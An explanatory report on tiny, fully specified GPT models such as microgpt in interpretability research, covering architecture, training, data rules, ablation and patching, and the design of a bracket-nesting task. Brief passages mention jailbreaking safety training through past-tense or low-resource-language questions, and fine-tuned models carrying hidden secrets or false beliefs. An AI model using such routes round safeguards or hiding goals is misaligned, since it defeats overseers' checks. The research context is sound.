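# Tiny, fully specified GPT models in interpretability: studying generalisation and making the results reliable

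## What a tiny, fully specified model is

A tiny, fully specified model is a small language model that a researcher trains from scratch on data generated by a rule the researcher wrote. It may have a few thousand parameters or a few million, far fewer than any commercial system, and it trains in minutes or hours on one machine. Researchers build these models to study how language models in general come to behave as they do. Training is quick enough to repeat many times, and because the researchers wrote the rule, they can always check the model's output against a correct answer.

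The work belongs to interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to find out what a model has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. Researchers have to investigate this because nobody programs a language model's behaviour line by line. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts the model's numbers (its parameters) to improve its predictions, and the behaviour results from those adjustments. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Mechanistic interpretability looks for the answers in the model's internal computation.

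Generalisation is what a model does with inputs that were absent from its training data. Observing outputs is of limited use for studying it, because several rules can usually fit one training set. Suppose a researcher trains a model to accept three-letter strings such as *aba* and *tot* and reject strings such as *abc* and *too*. The rule might be that the string reads the same backwards, or that its first and last letters match. These rules agree on all 17,576 possible three-letter strings, so no amount of three-letter data can separate them. They disagree on *abca*, whose end letters match but which reads *acba* backwards. A model with a perfect score on three-letter strings could be using either rule, or a memorised table of answers, which would have no entry for *abca*.

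### The parts of a GPT

Many of the tiny models in this research are GPTs (generative pre-trained transformers), which predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. The shortest complete example is *microgpt*, about 200 lines of plain Python that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in February 2026. The script downloads a list of 32,033 first names and trains a model on them to make up new ones.

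Text is first split into units called tokens, each with a numeric id. In microgpt, the letters *a* to *z* have ids 0 to 25, and a special marker with id 26 shows the start and end of a name, so *emma* becomes 26, 4, 12, 12, 0, 26. Commercial models use chunks of several characters, with about 100,000 different tokens. The ids are only labels. For each token, the model stores a list of 16 numbers, called its embedding, and it has another list of 16 for each of the 16 positions a token can occupy. Adding the two lists gives a vector that encodes the token and its position.

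The next step is attention. The model multiplies each position's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, and splits each of these among four attention heads, so that each head gets four numbers. A head computes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at every earlier one. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average the values. At the second *m* of *emma*, a head might put most of its weight on the *e*, which tells the model that there was a vowel two letters back. A fourth matrix mixes the output of the four heads into 16 numbers again. Information can move between positions only through attention, so someone who wants to know how a model compares two letters has much less of the model to search.

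The feed-forward layer, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It expands the 16 numbers to 64, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 16.

Attention and the MLP each add their result to the vector they started from. Engineers use these residual connections because they make deep networks easier to train, but they also help researchers study the model. The running sum is called the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a shared channel that every part of the model reads from and writes to. Since each part adds its own term to the sum, a researcher can remove one term and leave the others in place.

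A last matrix converts the final vector into 27 scores, one per token, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities for the next token. Microgpt has a single layer of attention plus MLP. Commercial models stack a hundred or more layers, with vectors of over 10,000 numbers, and Karpathy argues that the core layout stays the same at that scale. Researchers would have to test separately whether a large model also solves a given task the way a tiny one does.

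Every parameter sits in one of the matrices above, whose shapes Karpathy's code sets explicitly, so counting them is a matter of multiplication.

| Part | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| Position embeddings | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| Attention (query, key, value, output) | 4 × (16 × 16) | 1,024 |
| MLP | (64 × 16) + (16 × 64) | 2,048 |
| Output scores | 27 × 16 | 432 |
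| Total | | 4,192 |

The largest GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, had about 1.6 billion.

### Training it

The parameters start as small random numbers. At each training step, microgpt takes one name and, at every position, computes a probability for each possible next token. The loss at that position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. For *emma*, the script averages the losses from five predictions (four letters and the end marker). Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from calculus, then calculates how much a small increase in each of the 4,192 parameters would raise or lower the average loss. An optimiser called Adam uses these results to adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the loss.

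An untrained model that assigns equal probability to all 27 tokens has a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps, which take about a minute on Karpathy's laptop, the loss falls to about 2.37. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token has then risen from under 4% to just over 9%. The model now produces *kamon*, *karai* and *vialan*, along with a few real names such as *anna*.

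The second figure is less reliable than its two decimals suggest. The script prints the loss on one name at a time, and some names are harder than others. Early in training, the printed loss drops to 2.95 at the sixth step and rises back to 3.29 at the seventh. A programmer who blogs as Kartones ran a lightly modified copy with the same model size and list of names, and the last printed loss was 2.65 (*Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT*).

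### Where microgpt comes from

Karpathy had written small GPTs before. *minGPT*, from 2020, needed about 300 lines on top of PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. One of its demonstrations trains a GPT to add numbers, a task for which a rule can generate unlimited data. Researchers later used minGPT to study how 270 small classifiers generalise. *nanoGPT*, from 2022, is a rewrite with more emphasis on speed. It can reproduce the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. With smaller settings, it can train a model to produce passable imitations of Shakespeare in three minutes on one of those processors. *nanochat*, from October 2025, is the largest of these projects, at around 8,000 lines. According to Willison (2025), about $100 of rented computing is enough to train a version that can hold a conversation.

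In *MiniGPT*, Joseph (2026) independently rebuilt the design in a single notebook after studying nanoGPT. The smaller of the two resulting models has 826,433 parameters, which is still tiny for the purposes of this report.

One person can read all of the code for one of these minimal GPTs in an afternoon and know what every operation does. Microgpt takes this simplicity furthest, but it is slow because it handles one number at a time. The slowness is easy to avoid. In a comment under Karpathy's code, a programmer with the username chanjoongx describes a version that uses the numerical library NumPy and takes 0.15 milliseconds per step, about 250 times as fast. At that rate, a full run of 1,000 steps takes 0.15 seconds, and several hundred runs fit into a minute.

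### Four things to specify

A setup is fully specified if someone else could rebuild it exactly and would know what the model should have learned. This requires a complete description of the data rule, the architecture, the training procedure and the randomness.

The released version of microgpt specifies both the architecture, which consists of the matrices above, and the training procedure. The model is trained for 1,000 steps, with one name per step, using Adam with a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and falls steadily towards zero.

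It also fixes the random numbers, with a line near the top that sets the seed to 42. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. The generator's calculation is deterministic, so the same seed gives the same numbers, and two runs of microgpt with seed 42 start from identical weights. Without a seed, Python starts from the operating system's source of randomness (or from the clock, if there is none), and every run comes out different. According to the documentation of Python's *random* module, most of its algorithms may change between Python versions, so a careful specification also gives the version.

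In microgpt, the seed determines the initial weights, the order of the names and, after training, the sampling of new ones. Training takes 1,000 steps and uses one name per step, so the order also determines which 1,000 of the 32,033 names the model trains on. Two runs with different seeds would have about 31 training names in common. If they produced different models, one could not tell whether the initial weights or the training names had caused the difference.

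The remaining requirement is the data rule, and microgpt doesn't meet it. The microgpt script downloads a fixed version of a file from *makemore*, an earlier project of Karpathy's, which describes the contents as the 32,000 most common names for 2018 from the US Social Security Administration's website. But nobody could write down a rule for these names, which parents chose for reasons of fashion, family and sound. Karpathy points to some regularities, such as that names rarely have three consonants in a row, but these are tendencies, and there is no fact of the matter about whether *vialan* is a correct name. The lowest possible loss is also unknown. It must be above zero, because no model could tell from the first letter whether *emma* or *emily* is coming. Makemore's default model, with about 200,000 parameters, reaches a loss of about 1.92 on names outside its training set, and a better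 model might go lower.

Researchers who generate the training data themselves can work out almost everything about the task in advance. Microgpt builds its vocabulary from its input file, so swapping the data requires no other change to the code. For example, the file could list each of the three-letter strings described earlier on its own line with its verdict, as in *aba+* and *abc-*. The vocabulary then grows from 27 tokens to 29 and the parameter count to 4,256, because the token table and the output matrix each gain two rows. Exactly 676 of the 17,576 strings should be marked plus, so a model that always answered minus would be right 25 times in 26, and a score of 96% would not show that a model had learned the rule. If every string is equally likely, the best possible loss is an average of 1.95 over the five predictions, because the three letters are unpredictable and add ln 26 each,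 while the verdict and the end marker should add nothing. Judging whether a string of 14 parentheses balances is a task of the same kind.

A data rule also makes two otherwise vague terms precise. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same process as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it differs in some definite respect. For a model trained on a random half of the three-letter strings, a string from the other half is in-distribution, while *abca* is out-of-distribution only because of its length. With the names, one of the 31,000 that a run never reached is clearly in-distribution. A list of city names is not, but it differs from first names in many ways, so if the model did badly on it, nobody could tell which difference was the cause.

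### Looking inside

A mechanism is the computation inside a model that produces a behaviour, and researchers call the parts that carry it out a circuit. In the string task, for example, one attention head might copy the first letter's identity to the last letter's position, where the MLP compares the two letters.

Even this simple mechanism has two possible versions. The head could find the first letter by its position at the start of the string, or it could take whatever letter is two places back. Both versions pick the same letter in a three-letter string, but not in *abca*, where the first compares *a* with *a* and should answer yes, while the second compares *b* with *a* and should answer no. A researcher who knows which version the model uses can predict its answers on longer strings before running any. Testing *abca* alone would be less informative than it looks, because the reads-the-same-backwards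 rule also requires a no.

Researchers can test whether a suspected part is responsible for a behaviour by ablating it, which means removing or neutralising it. For example, they set the head's output to zero and see whether the model can still tell *aba* from *cba*. If it can, the head was not necessary. A failure is harder to interpret, because the later parts of the model never received such an input during training and may break down for that reason alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes resampling ablation, a variant that avoids this problem by replacing the part's output with the output it produces on a different input from the same task.

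Activation patching is a more specific test. *MURANO* (2026), a software package for such experiments, defines it as taking an internal value from a run on one input, inserting it at the corresponding place in a run on another, and measuring how the output changes. The string task needs three runs. In the first, the model reads *aba*, and the researcher stores the head's output at the last letter. In the second, the model reads *cba* and rejects it. In the third, the model reads *cba* again, but the stored output replaces the head's own. The two strings differ only in their first letter, so if the model now accepts *cba*, the head's output carried the information about that letter that the answer depended on. This result holds only for this pair of strings, and a claim about the whole task needs the same test on many more pairs.

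## Deciding whether a tiny model can answer the question

In the three-letter string task, there are 439,400 ways to change only the first letter of a string. With a model the size of microgpt, researchers can run an activation patching test on every one of them in minutes. They couldn't do the same for a commercial model that reads English, because they couldn't list all its possible inputs. They have to test a sample of prompts and hope that the model behaves similarly on the rest.

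Commercial models are the ones most people want to understand. A tiny model can be checked completely but is of no interest in itself, so whether to use one depends on the question. Researchers should decide this before building anything, because no later experiment can make up for what the setup left out.

### What the researcher gains

When the data follow a written rule, the researcher knows the right answer for every input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain why such control matters in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims. Observing a model supports claims of association, for example that one head's output tends to be large when two letters match. Ablation and patching support claims about an edit's average effect over a set of prompts. Counterfactual claims are harder to support because they concern what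 the model would have answered on one particular prompt under an intervention that nobody carried out. Joshi and colleagues consider these largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A data rule supplies part of that control, because the researcher knows which property of an input should decide the answer and can build a second input that differs only in that property.

Researchers can know the exact rule of a task without knowing the mechanism a network uses to perform it. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies on small networks that had learned group operations. (A group is a set of elements, such as the rotations of a square, with a rule for combining any two of them into another.) The researchers all knew the task's exact rule from the start, but their explanations of the mechanism differed. In 2023, one team explained the learned algorithm using representation theory,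 a branch of mathematics. In 2024, a second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another based on cosets, which are equal-sized pieces of a group. In 2025, a third team found both accounts incomplete and proposed a broader one that covers the two.

A tiny model also makes it practical to repeat a training run many times. Anyone with a laptop can train microgpt twenty times, but few groups can afford to do that at the size academic groups often use to compare architectures, about 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that at this size, changing the initial weights or the order of the data can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%, which is as large as many of the improvements being tested.

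Controlling the data also lets researchers test skills separately, whereas a loss measured on natural text mixes them. Allen-Zhu points out that Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, often reaches a low loss early by memorising and then does badly on complex reasoning. Allen-Zhu instead proposes five synthetic tasks, each isolating one skill, and compares them to the frictionless planes of physics. One task, Depo, gives the model a list of links between nodes and asks which node lies *k* steps from a given node. The model must answer without writing out intermediate steps. Raising *k* makes the reasoning deeper without changing the rest of the task.

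The researcher can also save a copy of the model after every training step and later find the step at which an attention head began to perform its function. At four bytes per parameter, microgpt occupies about 17 kilobytes, so copies from all 1,000 of its training steps take up about 17 megabytes. A thousand copies of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 would take up about half a terabyte.

### What the setup leaves out

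*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gives small transformers and large language models the same tasks. Besides size, the main differences it names between them are the large models' broad training data and post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

According to the quantisation model of neural scaling, a theory that Barez and colleagues describe, a language model learns a great many separate skills. Some are needed more often than others in the training data, and each may appear abruptly at its own time. In a large model trained on broad data, these skills compete for the same layers and the same residual stream. A tiny model trained only to classify strings can use every head for that task, and its circuit may be cleaner than anything in a large model, or just stranger.

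Generated data also differ statistically from natural text. In English, a few words make up much of any text, most words are rare, and nearly every word makes some others more likely to follow. Random strings lack these patterns because every letter is equally likely, whatever letters precede it. Training on them therefore does not push a model to learn mechanisms that use such patterns.

Tiny models also lose depth. Layers work in sequence, so a one-layer model cannot feed the output of one attention step into another. Allen-Zhu excludes copying and associative recall (finding the item that was paired with a given one earlier in the text) from the synthetic tasks because small, shallow models solve them easily. Such tasks show little about what stacked layers add.

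Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, writes in *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) that all current frontier models are reasoning models. Developers post-train these models with reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer. Nanda expects reasoning models to force a major rethinking of many interpretability methods. A tiny GPT that answers with a single plus or minus does no comparable thinking, so researchers can't use it to study the effects of this training.

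### Circuits peculiar to the task

An experiment with repeated letters shows how a narrow task can distort what a model learns. The researcher was interested in induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. They normally need two layers. A head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and a head in the second searches for that mark.

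Each training sequence had 24 letters, made up of a random block of six repeated four times (ABCDEFABCDEF and so on). Induction heads should be able to predict the letters after the first block. The models had one or two attention layers with four heads each, vectors of 32 numbers, no MLP, and between 5,000 and 10,000 parameters. They trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 256 random sequences. A third model had one layer with "smeared keys", which blend each token's key with the previous token's key so that a single layer is enough for induction.

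All three models learned to avoid predicting the current letter again. The researcher found this in the direct path, which runs from a letter's embedding to the output scores without passing through attention. Multiplying the path's two matrices gives a 26 × 26 table of how much each letter raises or lowers the score of every letter. The sum of the table's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, Σλ / Σ|λ|, is near 1 if the path promotes the current letter and near −1 if it suppresses it. This ratio was very close to −1 in all three models. Two of the four heads in the smeared-key model and every head in one layer of the two-layer model suppressed the previous few letters. The researcher called these anti-induction heads.

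This is probably because the task has so few candidates. After the first block, at most six letters can come next. A model that cannot predict which one can still rule out the last three, which cuts its loss from ln 6 (1.79) to ln 3 (1.10). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ruling out three would barely reduce the loss.

| Test | Loss, one layer with smeared keys | Loss, two layers |
|---|---|---|
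| Random sequences from the task | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Sequences of doubled letters, such as AABBCC | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| XYZRSTABCDEF, continued with XYZRSTXYZRST | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| XYZRSTABCDEF, continued with ABCDEFABCDEF | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Because the rule is known, we can calculate the best possible loss. Six unpredictable letters at ln 26 each, averaged over 24 positions, give 0.81 (or 0.71 if scoring starts at the second letter). Neither model had fully solved the task. Both did much worse on doubled letters, which the rule allows but which appear in only about one sequence in 17,576, too rarely to affect the average noticeably. The researcher found this weakness by reading the weights. The last two rows use strings from outside the task, with two different blocks instead of the one in each training string. The two-layer model gave much more probability to starting again from the beginning, while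 the smeared-key model gave substantial probability to both continuations. Their ordinary test losses did not reveal this difference.

Three models are too few to tell how often other seeds would produce the same heads. But it would have been wrong to conclude from these heads that language models suppress repeats, and more runs of the same setup would not have revealed the mistake. A run with longer blocks might have, since suppression should help less as the number of candidates grows.

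### Sorting the questions

A tiny model is well suited to the question "Can training produce this mechanism?" because one clear example is enough to answer it. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) studies a similar question using cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. Each cell's next value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours, so there are eight patterns to learn. Under Rule 150, the next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1, so changing any single cell flips the answer. A model that judged an unfamiliar pattern by the patterns most similar to it would therefore get it wrong every time, so getting it right requires something other than interpolation.

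Some of the two-layer transformers learned Rule 150 and others didn't. For two of the eight patterns, some runs settled on a consistent but different rule. The paper describes its result as "proof of possibility, not performance", so success in a minority of runs is enough. The failures would be a serious weakness if the aim were to show that transformers reliably learn the rule. If every run had failed, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because the model might have been too small or the training too short.

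Tiny models are equally well suited to testing whether a property of the data changes the rule the model learns. The test needs two training sets that differ in that property, and enough runs on each to distinguish its effect from variation between random seeds. Doing the same with a commercial model would mean paying to train it twice. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment of this kind by Qin and colleagues, who varied the syntactic complexity of the training text and found that the data mixture determined whether models learned hierarchical rules of grammar or surface shortcuts.

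Some questions cannot be studied in a model that has already been trained. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* tests five pretrained large language models on most of the tasks that its small transformers learn. It omits the tasks in which the answer depends on a few hidden positions in the input, because a model can learn which positions matter only by training on the task.

Tiny models can't show how common a mechanism is in deployed models. If a mechanism appears in 290 of 300 tiny models, the researcher has measured its frequency among the seeds of one setup. Commercial models are a different population, so training another 3,000 seeds would not help estimate the mechanism's frequency among them.

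Tiny models are also poorly suited to questions about amounts and timing. The best-studied example is grokking, in which a model fits its training data early but starts to generalise only after much more training. Barez and colleagues note that the standard grokking setup differs from language model pretraining in the size of the dataset, the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and the number of passes over the data. No study has yet shown that numerical results from this setup also hold for language model pretraining. A researcher can use the setup to learn that delayed generalisation happens, and perhaps why, but not to predict the step at which it will happen in a large model.

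### Other models to consider

Simple natural language is an obvious remedy when a tiny model's artificial data is the problem. TinyStories is a collection of children's stories, and models with one or two layers and a few million parameters can learn to write in the same style. One such model, with a single layer and 21 million parameters, wrote a grammatical story in which a boy called Caleb meets someone else called Caleb. These models have to handle grammar, names and plot at once, which restores some of the competition between skills. However, no rule determines how a story should continue. A researcher can see that the second Caleb is a mistake, but cannot list the inputs on which the model should avoid that mistake.

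Public suites of models offer more realism without requiring researchers to train anything. EleutherAI's Pythia includes several versions of the same model trained with different seeds. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters to compare how one type of attention head develops. However, the publisher has already chosen the data and the number of seeds, so testing the effect of different data still requires training new models.

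A researcher who needs a known mechanism, not just a known rule, can build that mechanism into the model. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, so the researcher knows the circuit in advance. But compiled weights look very unlike trained weights, and a method that works on them may fail on a trained model.

Interchange intervention training produces weights closer to those of an ordinary model. The researcher writes down the intended computation, say adding *a* and *b* first and then *c*, and assigns each step to a part of the network. During training, the model runs on two inputs, such as (1, 2, 3) and (5, 5, 5), and the procedure copies the part responsible for *a* + *b* from the second run into the first. If the network implements the plan, it should output 10 + 3 = 13, and the loss penalises any other answer. Researchers later found that models trained this way could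 still use parts that the plan had left idle. A stricter version therefore also swaps values in the idle parts and penalises the model if its answer changes. These models are useful for testing interpretability methods, but a good score on them still depends on how realistic the imposed algorithm was. They also cannot show what training would have produced unaided, which is often what researchers want to know.

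The remaining option is to fine-tune a large model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples. Researchers have used this to train models to hold false beliefs about baking, give risky financial advice or hide a secret word. These models have the depth and fluent language that tiny models lack. But *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found a serious flaw in 33 such models, built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

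The researchers measured the average difference in internal activations between each fine-tuned model and its original on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. Those differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model trained to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cosy cat coffee. An AI agent with this kind of evidence was over 30 times better at identifying the details of the fine-tuning than agents that could only chat with the models.

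The trace probably comes from overfitting, because all the examples in a narrow dataset share a subject. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. An interpretability method can appear to uncover a hidden goal when it has only detected this trace, and a goal acquired in ordinary training might not leave one.

### The dispute over toy models

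Biderman and colleagues make a general case for experiments on training. They argue that AI researchers too often treat a model as a finished object and repair its behaviour afterwards. These repairs are brittle. For example, users have got round safety training by putting a forbidden question in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Explaining why a finished model gave a certain answer accounts for only one set of weights, whereas explaining why training produced the behaviour can apply to every model that the same process yields. They suggest judging progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design a training procedure that produces the property they want.

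They also answer two objections. The first is that neural networks are too complex or too random for theory. They reply that scaling laws already predict a large model's loss from its size and computing budget, and that thermodynamics treats randomness statistically. The second is that safety cannot wait for a theory. They concede that stopgaps are often necessary, but blame many of the recurring failures on the habit of patching.

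This is an argument for control over training rather than for tiny models in particular, and much of its evidence comes from larger models trained on ordinary text, including Pythia. Biderman and colleagues also require a theory to hold beyond the cases that prompted it. A finding from a 4,000-parameter model meets that requirement only after somebody has tested it elsewhere.

Nanda, the best-known sceptic of research on toy models, once reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock). Nanda now lists interpreting toy models trained on algorithmic tasks among the field's past fads. In Nanda's view, the field has already learned the main lesson, that such models are sometimes interpretable, and deeper, more specific findings are unlikely to generalise.

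Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a similar argument in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They advise researchers to begin in settings that resemble important aspects of future systems. This excludes toy models, artificially fine-tuned models and even GPT-2 Small, which has about 30,000 times as many parameters as microgpt. They think it is too easy to end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise" in these models. They accept that projects of this kind can be great, but hold them to a higher standard, asking for a convincing connection to a goal that matters for safety and an objective task that would show progress towards it.

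The worry is reasonable, since the anti-induction heads are such a quirk. But the team also has a reason unrelated to transfer. They think artificial general intelligence may arrive fairly soon, which favours research that produces useful results quickly. A reader who expects more time has less reason to follow them. They agree that some of the field should do curiosity-driven basic science, but think researchers do too much of it because they enjoy it. In a comment under the article, one critic replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world.

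The article itself contains a partial counterexample. It lists superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, among the topics that have stayed relevant for years, and some of the early work on superposition used toy models. Rejecting all research on toy models would have excluded that work. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay by Christopher Potts of Stanford, recommends evaluating individual claims instead of dismissing whole areas.

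For a tiny-model project, that means stating at the outset what the result would predict about a larger model and how that prediction could be shown wrong. This can be difficult even for a good study. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), which draws on hundreds of small models, warns that individual attention heads may play a less isolated role in larger models, and that interpretable structure is harder to identify when nobody knows in advance how the model might generalise.

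## Building the task, the data and the model

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two rules a model learns when its training data fit both. The researcher has to keep the inputs on which the rules disagree out of the training data and use them for testing, so most of the work comes before the first training run. The researcher writes the task's rule, counts the possible inputs, lists the rival rules, sets aside the test inputs, chooses the smallest adequate model, fixes the training procedure, and records everything needed for a rerun.

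A small GPT that classifies strings of 14 parentheses can serve as a worked example. Its figures come from arithmetic, not from a trained model.

### From the rule to the diagnostic set

The model should answer yes if the brackets nest properly, as in `(()())`, and no otherwise. A short program can check this by adding one to a count at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket. The string nests properly if the count never drops below zero and finishes at zero. A length of 14 brackets is convenient because microgpt reads at most 16 tokens, and the start marker and the answer take up the other two.

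Each of the 14 positions holds one of two brackets, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 strings. Choosing seven positions for the opening brackets gives 3,432 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and an eighth of these, 429, nest properly. A program can also list all the strings and count each kind directly. If its totals differ from these figures, the code for the rule has a bug.

The obvious rival rule is to count, answering yes whenever a string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, whatever their order. Of the 3,432 strings with seven of each kind, 429 nest properly, so counting and nesting disagree on the other 3,003, such as those that begin with a closing bracket. The researcher keeps all 3,003 out of training as the diagnostic set. That leaves 13,381 strings, of which 429 nest properly and 12,952 have unequal counts. Both rules give the same answer on every one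 of these, so the training data are ambiguous between them.

Other rules deserve a place on the list too.

| Rule for answering yes | Nested strings accepted (of 429) | Unequal strings rejected (of 12,952) | Diagnostic strings accepted (of 3,003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properly nested | 429 | 12,952 | 0 |
| Equal counts | 429 | 12,952 | 3,003 |
| Equal counts, and opens with `(` | 429 | 12,952 | 1,287 |
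| Equal counts, opens with `(` and ends with `)` | 429 | 12,952 | 495 |
| Opens with `(` | 429 | 6,476 | 1,287 |
| Running count never below zero | 429 | 9,949 | 0 |
| Never (always answers no) | 0 | 12,952 | 0 |

Four of these rules fit the training data perfectly. A model that counted and checked both ends of the string would reject 84% of the diagnostic set, and a researcher who saw only that percentage might conclude that the model had nearly learned nesting. Looking at which strings the model accepts is safer.

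A model that had learned nesting would reject the whole diagnostic set, but so would a model that always outputs no, or one that has memorised the nested training strings and outputs no for everything else. To tell these apart, the researcher also has to hold out some ordinary strings. Holding out a tenth of each label leaves 386 nested strings for training and 43 for validation, and a model that had only memorised the 386 would reject the 43.

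### Balancing the labels

A model that always answers no is right on 96.8% of the 13,381 ambiguous strings. The usual remedy is to balance the labels. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) choose yes or no with equal probability for each example, then generate a string to match. In the parentheses task, 100,000 balanced draws would repeat each of the 386 nested training strings about 130 times and each negative about four times, so the positives would be much easier to memorise.

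On balanced data, a shortcut also has a recognisable accuracy. The rule "opens with `(`" accepts every positive and rejects exactly half the negatives, so it scores 75%. If a model's accuracy stalls near 75%, it is probably relying on the first bracket.

Negatives can also be too easy. Butoi and colleagues warn that a random string often looks so unlike a positive that a model can reject it without learning the rule. They make half their negatives by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing a few symbols in a positive. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) trains recurrent networks on bracket and counting languages, using negatives of three grades of difficulty: random strings, strings within a limited number of edits of a positive, and strings structurally close to a positive.

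This matters little for strings of 14 brackets. Of the 12,952 negatives, 6,006 have eight of one bracket and six of the other, so changing a single bracket would make the counts equal. Butoi and colleagues sample strings of up to 500 brackets, and at that length only about 7% of random negatives are one change away from equal counts.

In an ambiguous task, editing strings to make negatives can put labelled diagnostic strings into the training data. For example, two replacements turn `(())` into `())(`, which has equal counts but does not nest. A generator that checks only for nesting would accept this string as a negative, so the generator has to check each new string against every rival rule.

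### The smallest adequate model

A smaller model has fewer parts to examine when looking for a mechanism. The parentheses task needs five tokens (two brackets, two verdicts and the marker), which reduces microgpt to 3,488 parameters. A second layer adds 3,072, for a total of 6,560.

The model must be able to carry out every rule under comparison. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) write both bracket rules in a formal language built on counting. The equal-count rule can be checked by counting the opening and closing brackets and comparing the totals. The nesting rule also requires counting the positions at which the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, and this count must be zero. Because it depends on other counts, the formula has two levels. They prove that formulas with *k* levels can express exactly what a *k*-layer transformer can recognise, for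 an idealised transformer with limited numerical precision and no position embeddings, so two layers are enough for nesting.

Their experiments fit the theory well. They trained models to recognise strings with a given number of alternating blocks of *a*s and *b*s. One-layer models scored 100% with three blocks but 22% with four, and two-layer models scored 100% with four but 51% with five. One layer is even more limiting when the strings contain two types of bracket. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that the width of a one-layer transformer must then grow in proportion to the length of the string, even if the brackets nest only two deep.

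One-layer microgpt may still be able to judge 14 brackets of a single type, since it has position embeddings and handles only one length. But the one-layer models in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, which studies a very similar task, never learned nesting. If a researcher picked the 3,488-parameter model because it was the smallest, and then found that every run had learned to count, the choice of size might have determined that result.

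A control run can show whether the model is able to learn nesting at all. The researcher trains the same model on strings of all kinds, including diagnostic strings with the answer no, so that only the nesting rule fits the data. If the model still fails to learn nesting, the fact that it learns counting from the ambiguous data is not evidence of a bias towards counting. Butoi and colleagues make the same distinction, with separate experiments on what an architecture can express and what it tends to learn. Training both the one-layer and the two-layer model takes little compute and shows whether the result depends on depth.

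### Room to memorise

A researcher can check a claim on every input only if the list of inputs is short, but the labels of a short list are easy to memorise. For example, specifying which 429 of the 13,381 ambiguous strings are positive takes about 2,730 bits.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how much small transformers can store by training them on random labels, which a model can learn only by memorising. Their models stored about 0.785 bits per parameter, plus a constant of 625 bits. By that formula, the one-layer parentheses model could hold about 3,400 bits and the two-layer model about 5,800. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a much higher figure for GPT-style models, about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 12,600 bits for the one-layer model. Both estimates are rough because they come from models unlike the parentheses model, but the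 whole table of labels would fit by either estimate.

The parentheses task takes few bits to memorise partly because its answers are yes or no. One of Song and Ye's tasks, division modulo 113, has nearly as many possible inputs (12,656), but memorising the answers to half of them takes about 43,000 bits because each answer is one of 113 numbers.

Song and Ye found that small models often learned division without first memorising the training examples, even when they had the capacity to do so, because generalising was quicker. Memorising took longer the more of a model's capacity it used. By their fitted formula, a model needs about 37 passes over the data to memorise labels that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 passes if they fill half. Larger models therefore memorise the same data sooner, so a researcher who adds a layer to make nesting possible also speeds up memorising.

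*How much do language models memorize?* gives a different account, in which models memorise until they reach capacity and only then begin to generalise. The two accounts differ on what a model with spare capacity will do, so a capacity estimate can't replace the test on the 43 held-out positives.

Longer strings ease this tension. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 brackets, which a computer can still list easily, and 16,796 of them nest correctly. Memorising the ambiguous labels would take about 120,000 bits, far more than a model of this size could store on either estimate. The model would need a longer context window and there would be 64 times as many strings to check, but 20 brackets might well be the better choice for a real study. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* uses strings of up to 40 brackets, of which there are over a trillion, so it trains on a sample of 200,000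 distinct strings, each shown five times, and tests on 1,000 diagnostic ones.

### What the loss should cover

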